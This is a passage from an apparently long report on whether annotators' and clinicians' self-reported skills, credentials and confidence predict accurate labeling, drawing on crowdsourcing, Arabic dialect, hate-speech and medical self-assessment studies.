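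|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% |
| 10% | 85% | 53% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |

A developer can therefore mostly believe annotators who say they are women or have a college degree, but has reason to doubt the claim when many annotators say they are toxicologists. The calculation also assumes that everyone with the trait reports it. If a fifth of the people with a stigmatized illness don't report it, the 34% falls to 29%.

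In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) described how most answers to screening questions can be honest even when most of the people who get into the study are impostors. In four studies on Mechanical Turk, they found that a substantial number of participants misstated characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. Some participants could read the requirement in the study itself. Others worked it out after failing to qualify once, or guessed it from similar studies they had seen.

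The rate of false claims can be well above 2%. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a University of Pennsylvania study in which between 10% and 23% of participants misled researchers about their eligibility for a paid survey on flu vaccination, even when the payment was small. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites studies by Wessling and others in which between 24% and 83% of respondents were probably impostors. The 83% is a share of the people admitted to the study, so it doesn't mean that most people on the platform lie. If 1% of people had the required trait and 5% of the others falsely claimed it, about 83% of those admitted would be impostors.

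These results suggest that a developer shouldn't advertise a job for nurses and then ask candidates whether they are nurses. It is safer to ask about occupation earlier, among other questions, when nothing seems to depend on the answer. The developer should also keep each person's first answer and ignore later changes. These precautions become less effective over time because annotators trade information about tasks on online forums.

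False claims also make real qualifications look less useful than they are. Suppose genuine nurses label medical answers with 90% accuracy and everyone else manages 75%. If only 34% of self-described nurses are genuine, that group's average accuracy is 80%, and a 15-point advantage looks like a 5-point one. The advantage will look smaller still if people who lie to get work also label carelessly. A weak relation between claimed credentials and accuracy therefore doesn't show that real credentials are worthless.

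### Testing people who say they can program

Claims of programming skill are convenient to check because nearly every programmer can answer certain simple questions. Danilova and colleagues wrote 16 such multiple-choice questions and tried them on several groups. They knew that 50 participants could program, 17 of them computer science students from an advanced programming course and 33 professional developers. Another 100 were mostly non-programmers, half from a university study pool made up largely of economics students and half from Clickworker, a platform for small paid tasks. The group of most interest was 52 people who listed programming as a skill in their Clickworker profiles.

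Of those 52 people, 42% got fewer answers right than the weakest of the known programmers. Seven of them chose "I don't program" when asked about their experience at the end of the survey. The researchers had avoided unusually high pay to limit the incentive to lie, so some people may have been using a looser definition of programming in their profiles.

The researchers also asked 47 Clickworker members who had not claimed programming skill to pose as programmers. Participants were offered a base fee of two euros plus two euros for each correct answer, and they could search the internet. The table shows the share of each group that answered correctly.

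| Question | Known programmers | Claimed programming skill | Mostly non-programmers | Non-programmers paid to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which website do you use most for programming help? | 100% | 58% | 6% | 62% |
| What does a compiler do? | 100% | 79% | 33% | 77% |
| Which value fits a Boolean? | 100% | 79% | 25% | 77% |
| What is this function's parameter? | 100% | 63% | 13% | 28% |
| What does this short program return? | 94% | 46% | 7% | 26% |

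The first three questions test facts that people can look up, and the paid impostors did about as well on them as the people who had claimed the skill. The last two require reading a few lines of code, which was much harder to fake. Danilova and colleagues also tried a list of mostly invented programming languages, expecting impostors to claim some, but only 7 of the 47 did.

The last question in the table, about a program that prints "hello world" backwards, came from an earlier survey by some of the same researchers. They recruited 129 people through the survey company Qualtrics, all of whom said they could program. Only 33 (26%) answered the question correctly, the same rate as the non-programmers who were paid to pass. If the Qualtrics participants who couldn't program had instead passed at the 7% rate of the unpaid group, about 21% of the 129 would have been programmers. Some real programmers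 may have answered carelessly, but a 26% pass rate is hard to explain unless many of the claims were false or mistaken.

Other recruitment figures are less direct. For *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022) needed people who could work with Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. They surveyed only members of Prolific, a research recruitment platform, who had answered yes to its question about programming skills. Of 680 responses, 55 (8%) met the study's criteria. This shows that a yes to a broad question is weak evidence of a particular skill. It doesn't show how many people lied, since a good programmer may not know Node.js and the criteria included attention checks.

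*Lost at C* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI assistant, quotes Tahaei and Vaniea's comparison of recruitment methods, which found that computer science students from their university's mailing list had better programming skills and cost less than participants from the crowdsourcing platforms they tested. The university had already checked who was enrolled, so the list served as a form of verification. By contrast, *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* reports on 706 self-described developers from six recruitment platforms, and participants in every sample described rich experience. But those descriptions are also self-reports, so they can't show whether the original claims were true.

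### What platforms and developers can check

A platform may store what its members say about themselves without checking it. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024), which gives advice on recruiting through Prolific, warns that the platform does not verify or assess self-reported skills. Danilova and colleagues cite similar concerns about Freelancer.com, where employers rely on members' self-reported skills. Filtering for "programmers" on such a platform saves the developer from asking the question but doesn't make the answer more reliable.

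If a profession has a public register, a developer can look up a candidate's name and license number. This confirms that the license holder exists, but not that the candidate is that person. An identity check can confirm that too, but the license holder could still pass the account to somebody else, so a traditional credential check also has to cover who does the work. There is usually no register for characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation, and asking for proof would be intrusive.

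Interviews can catch some impostors. *Flagged for Fraud* draws on three case studies of people who falsely claimed to be eligible for health research, and divides warning signs into red and yellow flags. Suspected impostors often couldn't give specific details about the condition they said they had, or gave details that didn't fit it. They kept their cameras off, paused oddly before answering and used internet phone numbers. Yellow flags are behaviors that genuine participants also show, though less often, so a developer who rejected anyone who showed one would lose real experts too.

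Short knowledge tests cost less than interviews, and even an imperfect question can help a lot. In Danilova and colleagues' study, all the known programmers and 28% of the paid impostors correctly answered a question about a function's parameter. If the developer looking for nurses had a nursing question that worked equally well, all 100 nurses would pass, along with about 55 of the 198 impostors, and the share of real nurses in the group would rise from 34% to 65%.

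The candidate may not be the one answering. Danilova and colleagues recommended time limits for questions whose answers people can look up. On a question about recursive functions, 36 of the 47 paid impostors found the right answer, but only 8 did so within 30 seconds. The same limit would have excluded 4 of the 50 known programmers. These tests were run before chatbots were widely available. A candidate can now paste a question into a chatbot and have the answer in seconds, even if the question requires reading code, so neither time limits nor code questions protect as well as they did in 2021. If every impostor passes, the share of genuine programmers goes back to 34%. Cheating would be harder in a supervised test or a live interview with follow-up questions.

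### Does a true credential help?

Even a verified credential is useful for selecting annotators only if people who hold it label more accurately. *Calpric* (Qiu, Lie and Austin, 2023) compared law students with Mechanical Turk annotators on passages from privacy policies. Both groups had to decide, for example, whether a passage said that an app shares its users' contact details. Ten people from each group labeled 600 items, and the researchers accepted a group's label for an item only if at least eight of the ten agreed.

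| | Law students | Mechanical Turk annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an accepted label | 83% | 81% |
| Average agreement | 91% | 88% |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 99% | 98% |
| Cost per accepted label | $8.20 | $0.92 |

Law students had produced the reference labels in an earlier project, so any bias in those labels would favor law students. The law students still scored only one point higher, at nine times the cost.

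However, the accuracy figures don't show that a single law student and a single Mechanical Turk annotator are equally good, because the rule for accepting labels hides differences in skill. Suppose the question has two possible answers and annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, at least eight of ten will agree on 93% of the items, and the accepted labels will be almost perfect. If each is right only 65% of the time, they will reach that threshold on only 27% of the items, but the accepted labels will still be 98% accurate.

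Individual labels were less accurate than the accepted ones. In a separate test on three privacy policies, Qiu and colleagues found that single labels from Mechanical Turk annotators were right 78% of the time.

The acceptance rates are therefore better evidence about skill than the accuracy figures. If law students had been much more accurate individually, they should have agreed on many more items, but the two groups' acceptance rates differed by only two points. A legal education apparently added little on this task. The comparison is weaker evidence about the fifth or so of items that each group failed to agree on, because the accuracy figures leave them out, and legal training could have been most useful on those. A developer who applied the same rule to toxic comments might throw away many of the coded insults they wanted experts for.

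There are other reasons not to generalize from this result to all credentials. Qiu and colleagues had given the Mechanical Turk annotators qualification tests on the kinds of data they would label, so the study compared a credential with a test, not with no screening. Privacy policies are also supposed to make sense to ordinary users. Qiu and colleagues argue that an average reader's interpretation is relevant even when a policy is hard to understand, because companies rely on these policies to obtain users' consent. Ordinary readers aren't expected to know whether two drugs interact, so a medical license could matter more for labeling that kind of content.

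Task design affected accuracy more than the credential did. Mechanical Turk annotators' labels were right 55% of the time when they had to find the relevant passages in a whole policy, and 78% of the time when the software picked out short passages for them. Experts were also hard to hire. At $20 an hour, Qiu and colleagues recruited only three law students in four weeks and had to raise the pay to $31. Higher pay attracts more experts, but it also gives non-experts more reason to claim the credential.

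Years of experience, another common requirement, may stop predicting skill after the first few years. Danilova and colleagues describe a study by Bergersen and others in which 65 professional developers spent two days on Java programming tasks. Experience was most closely related to skill in the first year, and the relation disappeared after about four years. If labeling is similar, excluding beginners would help when hiring annotators, but preferring someone who truthfully claims 15 years' experience to someone with five would not.

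### What published datasets report

Users of a published dataset usually have to rely on the accompanying paper to learn who labeled the data. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier audit of machine learning papers that used Twitter data. Among papers with a new human-labeled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the annotators were, and 55% reported how many there were.

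*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The researchers used one of Google's Gemini models to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Annotators' expertise was among the best-documented details, reported 86.5% of the time, while papers mentioned training for only 18.7% of tasks.

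The 86.5% reporting rate is inflated because it includes tasks that the audit classed as needing no special knowledge, about 40% of the total. Papers didn't report expertise for 361 of the remaining 1,606 tasks, where it could matter, so the reporting rate for those tasks was about 78%. This figure is also approximate, because two people reading the same paper for the audit chose the same expertise category only 52% of the time, and the Gemini model matched the final human labels about as often.

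Among crowdsourced tasks, the share with reported screening of annotators rose from about half in 2018–2021 to between 59% and 72% in 2022–2025. The later figure is a range because a few of the screened tasks used crowdsourced annotators together with other people. As a share of all tasks, reported screening of crowdsourced annotators fell from 24.3% to 17.9%, because crowdsourcing itself fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0%. Screening here includes requirements such as a 95% approval rate on past jobs, which may show that someone is reliable but doesn't confirm a qualification.

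Meanwhile, researchers increasingly describe their annotators as experts. The share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2% between the two periods. Papers on hate speech, bias and other social uses of language were more likely than other papers to omit their annotators' expertise. The audit's 26 categories don't include whether anyone verified that expertise, and the Gemini model was instructed to count people with "self-reported relevant experience" as having medium expertise. The audit's figures therefore can't distinguish verified expertise from self-reported expertise.

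## Does claimed knowledge predict accurate labels for toxic content?

No published study seems to have tested whether annotators who claim more knowledge of hate speech, slang or moderation rules label toxic content more accurately. The evidence is therefore indirect, and the most useful part concerns dialects.

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in several languages, lists how much experience its 17 annotators said they had with toxic language, both as targets and as readers. About three annotators per language are too few to show whether experience improves accuracy. The answers are also hard to interpret, since one annotator reported average experience of being targeted but no experience of seeing toxic language. Experience may also change what people want removed without making them better at recognizing toxic content. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which reviews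 research on toxicity labeling, cites a finding that people's own experiences of harassment affect their attitudes toward filtering toxic content.

### Attitudes and the labeling of misogyny

The closest thing to a direct test used self-reported attitudes instead of knowledge. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, recruited 109 people on Mechanical Turk to label tweets addressed to public figures likely to attract misogynistic abuse. Each annotator marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". Afterwards they filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values and sexist attitudes. For the reference labels, two of the researchers labeled the tweets independently, and a third, an expert in discrimination and media law, decided the final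 labels.

| Self-report | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with share of tweets marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity (wanting to act on one's principles) | −0.61 | 0.57 |
| Benevolent sexism (seeing women as needing protection) | −0.47 | 0.48 |
| Agreeableness | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Moral self (identifying with moral values) | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | −0.43 |
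| Hostile sexism | −0.17 | 0.13 |

Most of these correlations with accuracy are stronger than the typical 0.29 for self-rated skill. But the two columns show nearly opposite patterns, because whatever went with marking more tweets as hate speech also went with lower accuracy. In the reference labels, 90 of the 140 tweets (64%) were not hate speech. Annotators' average accuracy on the first task was also 64%, so someone who marked every tweet as not hate speech would have done about as well. On the second task, annotators marked roughly 59% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 36% in the reference labels, so people who were reluctant to use the label had an advantage.

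The questionnaires may therefore have measured how readily people call something hate speech rather than how well they recognize it. If most of the tweets had been hateful, the same correlations might have shrunk or changed sign. A developer who selected annotators on these traits could end up with a team whose accuracy varies with how much of the content is hateful.

Political views raise a similar problem. Left-leaning annotators were 70% accurate on the first task, compared with 58% for centrists and 63% for right-leaning annotators. The left-leaning annotators may have been more careful, or they may have used roughly the same threshold as the three researchers.

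### Activists and community members

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely in this field. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), the experts in earlier studies included activists, content moderators, doctoral students in linguistics and specialists in language technology. These people know different things, and few of them qualified as experts by rating their own knowledge.

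In the best-known comparison, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racist activists label tweets and compared their labels with those of crowdsourced annotators recruited without any selection. The crowdsourced annotators were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech and agreed with each other less. *An Information Retrieval Approach* connects such over-labeling with "keyword-spotting", in which untrained annotators react to an offensive word without considering how the writer is using it.

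Later papers treat the crowdsourced annotators' extra labels as errors. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* describes them as "wrongly" labeling items as hate speech, and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes them as mislabeling content. Both papers apparently assume that the activists' labels are correct, but the same numbers could mean that the activists missed hate speech. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* also cites a warning that activists may have their own biases. Waseem's result shows that activists label differently, but without a separate reason to trust their labels, it can't show that they label better. It is also weak evidence about self-reported expertise, because the activists were identified by their activism rather than by what they claimed to know.

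Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, show more clearly what local knowledge adds. They studied 1,851 tweets with images from people connected to a Chicago gang member. Two of the annotators were community members who used Twitter and knew the area's language and gang activity. A local violence prevention organization chose them, and a researcher confirmed their expertise. The other two were social work students, who spent a week observing Twitter users from the dataset and practiced on 100 posts with feedback.

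All four marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use. The two groups largely agreed about loss and substance use, but not about aggression:

| | Share of tweets marked as aggression | Correlation between the two annotators' aggression labels |
|---|---|---|
| Community experts | 13.4% and 20.3% | 0.54 |
| Students | 2.9% and 4.8% | 0.23 |

In about 95% of the two groups' disagreements about aggression, the community experts had marked it and the students hadn't. Many of the images in these cases contained hand gestures. The groups disagreed on about 19% of all tweets, but on about 42% of those with a hand gesture. In interviews, the community experts explained that a gang's sign can show membership or contempt for that gang, depending on how it is made. Hand gestures had no detectable effect on the students' aggression labels. Patton and colleagues pointed out that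 hiring more non-experts would probably not have revealed the gestures' meaning, because they would have missed it too.

This is good evidence that some annotators understand content that others can't, but without reference labels, it isn't evidence that they label more accurately. Different priorities may also explain part of the gap. Patton and colleagues suggested that the community experts marked more aggression because overlooking a threat could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about Black teenagers. Hand gestures also increased disagreement between the two community experts, so their knowledge didn't settle every case.

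Local knowledge didn't simply make people stricter, either. When the groups disagreed about substance use in an image showing a joint, the students were nearly always the ones who had marked it. Waseem's activists also used the hate speech label less than the crowdsourced annotators did. So a developer can't imitate expertise by telling ordinary annotators to be stricter or more lenient.

In both studies, other people identified the experts. A local organization's nomination is probably more reliable than a candidate's own claim, because the organization has seen the person deal with the community and gains little from exaggerating. Neither study tested whether the same people would have identified themselves as experts if the researchers had asked, for example, who knew Chicago gang slang.

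### Language and dialect

Claimed knowledge should predict ability best for language, because people get constant feedback on their fluency. Language learners' self-ratings correlate with their measured ability at about 0.47. Recognizing toxic content often requires this kind of knowledge. In Arabic, for example, the same expression can be polite in one country and abusive in another. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) gives the examples of a word that is a common slur in Morocco but names a style of singing in Yemen, and a phrase that wishes someone good health in Syria or Lebanon but tells them to go to hell in Morocco.

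Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, compared two sets of hate speech labels for about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. One set came from annotators living in Morocco. The other came from "country experts" with verified knowledge of the local dialect and culture, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. The annotators in Morocco were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also more lenient toward Moroccan posts than toward those from nearly all the other countries. Bergman and Diab thought these annotators either recognized harmless sarcasm and idioms or gave their compatriots the benefit of the doubt.

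Part of the Moroccan advantage could come from the reference labels. The Moroccan country experts agreed with each other 92% of the time, compared with 64% for the Egyptian experts. Annotators can't consistently match experts who disagree, so measured accuracy on Egyptian posts would have been lower even if the annotators had understood every word.

Asking people where they live or grew up is safer than asking how many dialects they know. Many Arabic speakers can follow Egyptian because it dominates film and television. Bergman and Diab warned that these speakers may consider themselves fluent and still miss local expressions, and they recommended testing annotators on each dialect.

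In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) asked 22 native Arabic speakers which dialect they grew up with and which others they knew. The annotators then labeled 1,400 sentences for sarcasm, and the researchers scored these labels against those given by the people who wrote the sentences. The task was to detect sarcasm, not toxicity, but both require annotators to see past the literal words. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of sarcastic sentences that annotators found with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were right.

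| Dialect of the sentence | Native speakers | Average of the other three groups | Flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Levantine | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Gulf | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Maghrebi (North African) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Abu Farha and Magdy concluded that annotators generally do better on their own dialect and that researchers should recruit native speakers. The table only weakly supports this. Native speakers had no advantage on Egyptian or Levantine sentences, and their advantage on Gulf sentences comes from 62 labels by a single person. Comparing one group's scores across dialects can also mislead, because F1 depends on how common sarcasm is. Sarcasm was much more common in the Maghrebi sentences than in the Gulf ones, so labeling by coin flip would produce a higher F1 on the Maghrebi sentences.

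Claimed knowledge of another dialect was a worse predictor of accuracy. In seven cases, speakers of one dialect labeled sentences in another that some of them had said they knew. Those who claimed to know it scored higher than the others in two cases, lower in four and the same in one. In the largest comparison, Egyptians labeled formal Arabic, and those who said they knew it scored 0.15 while the others scored 0.23. There were too few annotators to prove that the claims were worthless, but this is the closest anyone has come to testing claimed language knowledge against labels, and it found no consistent benefit.

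Developers could ask about each item instead. For *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition in identifying Arabic dialects, annotators first said whether a tweet would be valid in a dialect of their own country, and rated how dialectal it was only if they answered "yes" or "not sure". This screens out text that annotators know they don't understand, but not text they confidently misread. Abu Farha and Magdy's Egyptian annotators identified more than half of the Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi sentences as Egyptian. Some of those sentences may have been natural in both dialects, but the annotators had no reason to think they should skip the ones that weren't.

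Matching annotators to dialects may matter for only some texts. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) used a program to score texts from 0 (formal standard Arabic, which most educated speakers can read) to 1 (strongly dialectal). The texts came from 15 datasets whose creators had assigned them to Arabic speakers at random. Twelve of the datasets involved tasks such as detecting offensive language, sarcasm or sentiment, and in eight of those twelve, annotators were clearly less likely to agree unanimously on more dialectal texts. Keleg and colleagues therefore recommended sending strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of the dialect and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest. In six of the datasets, more than half the texts were close to standard Arabic.

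Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they couldn't check whether native speakers agreed more. They also noted that agreement doesn't make a label accurate. In one of their examples, all three annotators labeled a strongly dialectal comment as hate speech. The comment contains the insult "you insect" in standard Arabic, so they could have labeled it without understanding the rest. To label a comment as harmless, an annotator has to understand all of it. This may be why the drop in agreement was most consistent for texts that the majority considered inoffensive. Annotators who don't know a dialect may therefore be especially unreliable at identifying harmless posts.

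### Meta's dialect routing

Meta's moderation of Arabic may show what happens when a company doesn't match content to people who understand it. After fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (BSR, 2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers. One possible cause was that Arabic posts didn't reach moderators who understood the dialect. BSR raised this as a possibility for Meta to investigate and didn't measure how many errors it might have caused. Other plausible causes included a shortage of moderators when cases rose up to tenfold on peak days.

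BSR was also concerned about Meta's classifiers, the programs that flag posts automatically. Meta trained them on moderators' decisions, so they had probably learned the moderators' misunderstandings of Palestinian Arabic. A classifier that learns a moderator's mistake can repeat it on every similar post.

BSR recommended that Meta keep working on ways to route Arabic posts by dialect and region. Meta initially promised only to assess whether this was feasible. In September 2024, Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* reported that moderators for social media companies still had to judge posts from anywhere in the Arab world. It drew partly on interviews with moderators and with current and former employees of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X.

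Two months later, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of a post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that the company tested the system on content about the conflict in Sudan. In its final update on the BSR review, Meta (2025) marked the recommendation as complete and said it expected fewer errors. It published no error rates from before and after the change and didn't explain how it decides which moderators understand which dialect. If it relies on moderators' own claims, Abu Farha and Magdy's results are a reason to ask which dialect they grew up with and to test them on any others.

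Testing annotators requires people who already know the language. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, a 2024 *Guardian* article copied by News Sniffer, reports that Meta has experts grade samples of moderators' decisions against its policies. Internal documents described this grading as "unfeasible" for some Hebrew content, and a former employee blamed a lack of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. A developer with nobody who knows a dialect has little choice but to trust the first few people who claim to know it, at least until they can check each other's work.

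### Knowing the word and knowing the rule

Even a fluent annotator can give the wrong label under a written policy. For example, Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The *2024 Annual Report* (2025) of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, records that Meta now allows this in certain contexts, which effectively ended the blanket ban.

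Suppose a post calls a listed person a shaheed. To label it correctly, an annotator has to answer several questions:

1. What does the word mean in this dialect and this sentence?
2. Is the person on Meta's list?
3. Is the writer praising an attack, mourning a relative or reporting the news?
4. Does the current rule allow that use?

Fluency is enough to answer the first question and helps with the third. It doesn't help with the fourth, whose answer changed even though the word's meaning didn't. An annotator who accurately reported excellent Arabic could have labeled such posts correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

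This limits how well any claim of language knowledge can predict accuracy. If the claim is related to accuracy only through real language skill, and the relations are roughly linear, then

r(claim, accuracy) = r(claim, language skill) × r(language skill, accuracy).

Suppose claimed knowledge correlates with language skill at 0.47, and language skill correlates with labeling accuracy at 0.5 because accuracy also depends on policy knowledge and care. Claims would then correlate with accuracy at about 0.24. The correlation would be higher among annotators from many countries labeling strongly dialectal posts, since language skill would explain more of their mistakes. It would be close to zero among native speakers of the same dialect, who differ little in fluency. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), which presents an Argentine dataset, may describe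 such a group. Its annotators were native speakers of the local Spanish dialect who used social media often, and every applicant passed a paid trial on the guidelines.

Companies usually teach policy knowledge instead of asking about it. Meta's *How review teams are trained* (2024) states that moderators get at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, then practice on a replica of the real system. Much less instruction can also help. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed far more often once they had detailed guidelines. One of the nine annotators Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed said he would follow a definition of hate speech if the instructions gave one, and would otherwise use his own.

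Moderation experience could even lower accuracy if it involved different rules. Another of these annotators said that past tasks had "conditioned" her to assume that true hate speech should call for violence, openly or implicitly, or at least be somewhat worse than "just politically incorrect". Hettiachchi and colleagues' definition also covered speech that merely treats women as inferior, so her assumption could have led her to dismiss some of it as politically incorrect. She added that she always put the task's instructions first, which should have prevented this mistake where the instructions were clear. But a developer who asked about her experience would have learned only that she had labeled hate speech before, not which definition she had in mind.

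## Do clinicians know when their medical judgments are right?

Self-reports should predict accuracy better in medicine than in labeling toxic content, because many medical questions have a right answer and physicians spend years learning to find it. More of the evidence is also direct, since researchers have tested physicians' self-ratings.

### Physicians' ratings of their own competence

In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies that compared physicians' opinions of their own skill with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or a supervisor's rating. They screened 725 articles and kept 17, leaving out studies of medical students. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relation between self-assessment and competence, and seven showed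 a positive relation.

This count probably makes self-ratings look worse than they are. Davis and colleagues didn't average the results because the studies measured such different skills. A small study with an unclear result therefore counts as much as a large one with a clear result. For example, one study found no significant correlation between 24 residents' ratings of their competence in critical care and their scores on a multiple-choice exam. If the true correlation were 0.29, a study of 24 people would detect it only about 28% of the time. Another study found correlations of 0.19 to 0.21 between 67 New Zealand general practitioners' ratings of their knowledge and their test scores. That is about as strong as the relation Lee and colleagues found for students putting lists in order, but Davis and colleagues counted it among the 13 failures. A newer review, *Cognitive perspectives on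 maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023), describes the same literature as showing that self-assessments predict performance, though only weakly to moderately.

Some of the seven positive results are also doubtful. Three came from comparing self-ratings with the opinions of supervisors or faculty, who may share a physician's mistaken impression. In one of these studies, 22 newly qualified British doctors agreed well with their supervisors about their clinical skills, but their self-ratings didn't correlate significantly with how well they performed those skills in a structured exam. Davis and colleagues also counted a study of 55 Canadian physicians as positive, even though those who thought themselves more sensitive to hidden emotions were less accurate at recognizing depression and anxiety. These physicians may have diagnosed distress more readily,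 much as some of Hettiachchi and colleagues' annotators were quicker to mark tweets as hate speech.

Two of the positive studies resemble annotation more closely, because physicians had to interpret photographs and short case descriptions:

- Among 414 pediatricians and pediatric gynecologists, those who called themselves skilled or experienced in detecting child sexual abuse matched an expert consensus on all seven interpretations of the cases. Less skilled respondents matched it on five. On descriptions of the physical findings, the scores were four and two out of seven.
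- Among 178 primary care and emergency physicians, those who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better at it, with an odds ratio of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.3). Davis and colleagues warned that the statistical methods may have exaggerated this result.

Both studies asked about a narrow skill and then tested that skill, which is when a self-rating is most likely to be accurate. Even so, up to 20% of the self-described experts on child abuse disagreed with the consensus about whether abuse had occurred, and a developer who hired every self-described expert would have hired them too.

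Several studies in the review found the worst self-assessment among the least skilled or the most confident physicians. In one, 93 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in giving knee injections and then injected a model knee. The more confident participants tended to do worse (r = −0.25). In another, of 311 family medicine residents, those who scored in the lowest quarter on an exam were poor at predicting their scores. The residents' result partly reflects the statistical effects behind the Dunning-Kruger dispute, but everyone overrating themselves equally can't explain the negative correlation for knee injections.

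### Medical students overestimate some skills and underestimate others

Blanch-Hartigan's *Medical students' self-assessment of performance* (2011) covers medical students, whom Davis and colleagues left out. It is the source of Zell and Krizan's correlation of 0.22 for medicine, which is based on 30 studies and 4,057 participants. It contains three meta-analyses because the studies use different designs. Some correlate self-ratings with scores, and others compare the average self-rating with the average score.

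According to a summary in *Verifying learning success* (Neubauer, Recker and colleagues, 2025), medical students judged their own performance with moderate accuracy and had no significant overall tendency to over- or underestimate it. They became more accurate over the course of medical school. Overestimation was more common when they talked to actors playing patients than when they took knowledge tests. This fits a small study in Davis and colleagues' review, in which 17 British general practitioners with extra training in children's palliative care recognized their gaps in biomedical knowledge but missed most of their needs in areas such as ethics and communication. Annotators of AI answers may likewise assess their own accuracy better when they judge a drug dose than when they judge a reply to a distressed user.

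Newer studies show that whether medical students overestimate or underestimate their performance depends heavily on the task. Handke and Friederichs (2026), in *Gender Differences in Medical Students' Self-Assessment*, asked 165 students in Germany what share of questions they would answer correctly on a 200-question test covering the whole medical curriculum. Nearly all guessed too low. But *First-year medical students' calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities* tested 157 students on a simulated patient and found that 98% overestimated how well they had taken the patient's history and 95% how well they had done the physical exam.

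Handke and Friederichs also found that students with higher scores misjudged themselves more. A score ten percentage points higher was associated with four to six more points of error. This is the reverse of the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. It would make sense if students all guessed low and their estimates varied much less than their scores, because the best students would then underestimate themselves the most.

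Women's estimates were about four to six points further from their scores than men's were, after accounting for semester and test score. Most of the women's errors were underestimates, as in research on women's estimates of their own IQ.

### Confidence on easy and hard cases

Physicians' confidence in a particular diagnosis might still be useful even if their general self-ratings aren't. Meyer and colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment, which the malpractice insurer CRICO describes in *Bold and Wrong*. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists received each case in stages, first the patient's history, then the physical exam, then the test results. After each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

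| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The internists' accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but their confidence was less than one point lower on a ten-point scale. If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, the internists were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

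Suppose a developer has 100 labels on items as hard as the easier cases, about 45 of them wrong, and 100 on items as hard as the harder cases, about 94 of them wrong. A second physician can check only half of the 200, so the developer sends the 100 with the lowest confidence. If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of two points at each level of difficulty, and are unrelated to accuracy within a level, the second physician will see 58% of the labels on harder items and 42% of those on easier ones. That covers about 53% of the mistakes, compared with 50% if the developer picked labels at random. A developer who knew which items were harder could send only those and cover 68%.

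Confidence would be a better guide than this if physicians who got a case wrong were less sure than those who got the same case right, but we can't tell that from the averages. The experiment also used only two hard cases, chosen for their difficulty, and coming up with a diagnosis is a different task from judging an answer a chatbot has already written. But the result agrees with Grüning and Krueger's finding that confidence stopped separating right answers from wrong ones on questions most people got wrong. Confidence was a useful guide to mistakes among Cocos and colleagues' annotators, who were labeling simple sentences and were usually right. It therefore seems to help filter out occasional mistakes, but not when nearly everyone is wrong.

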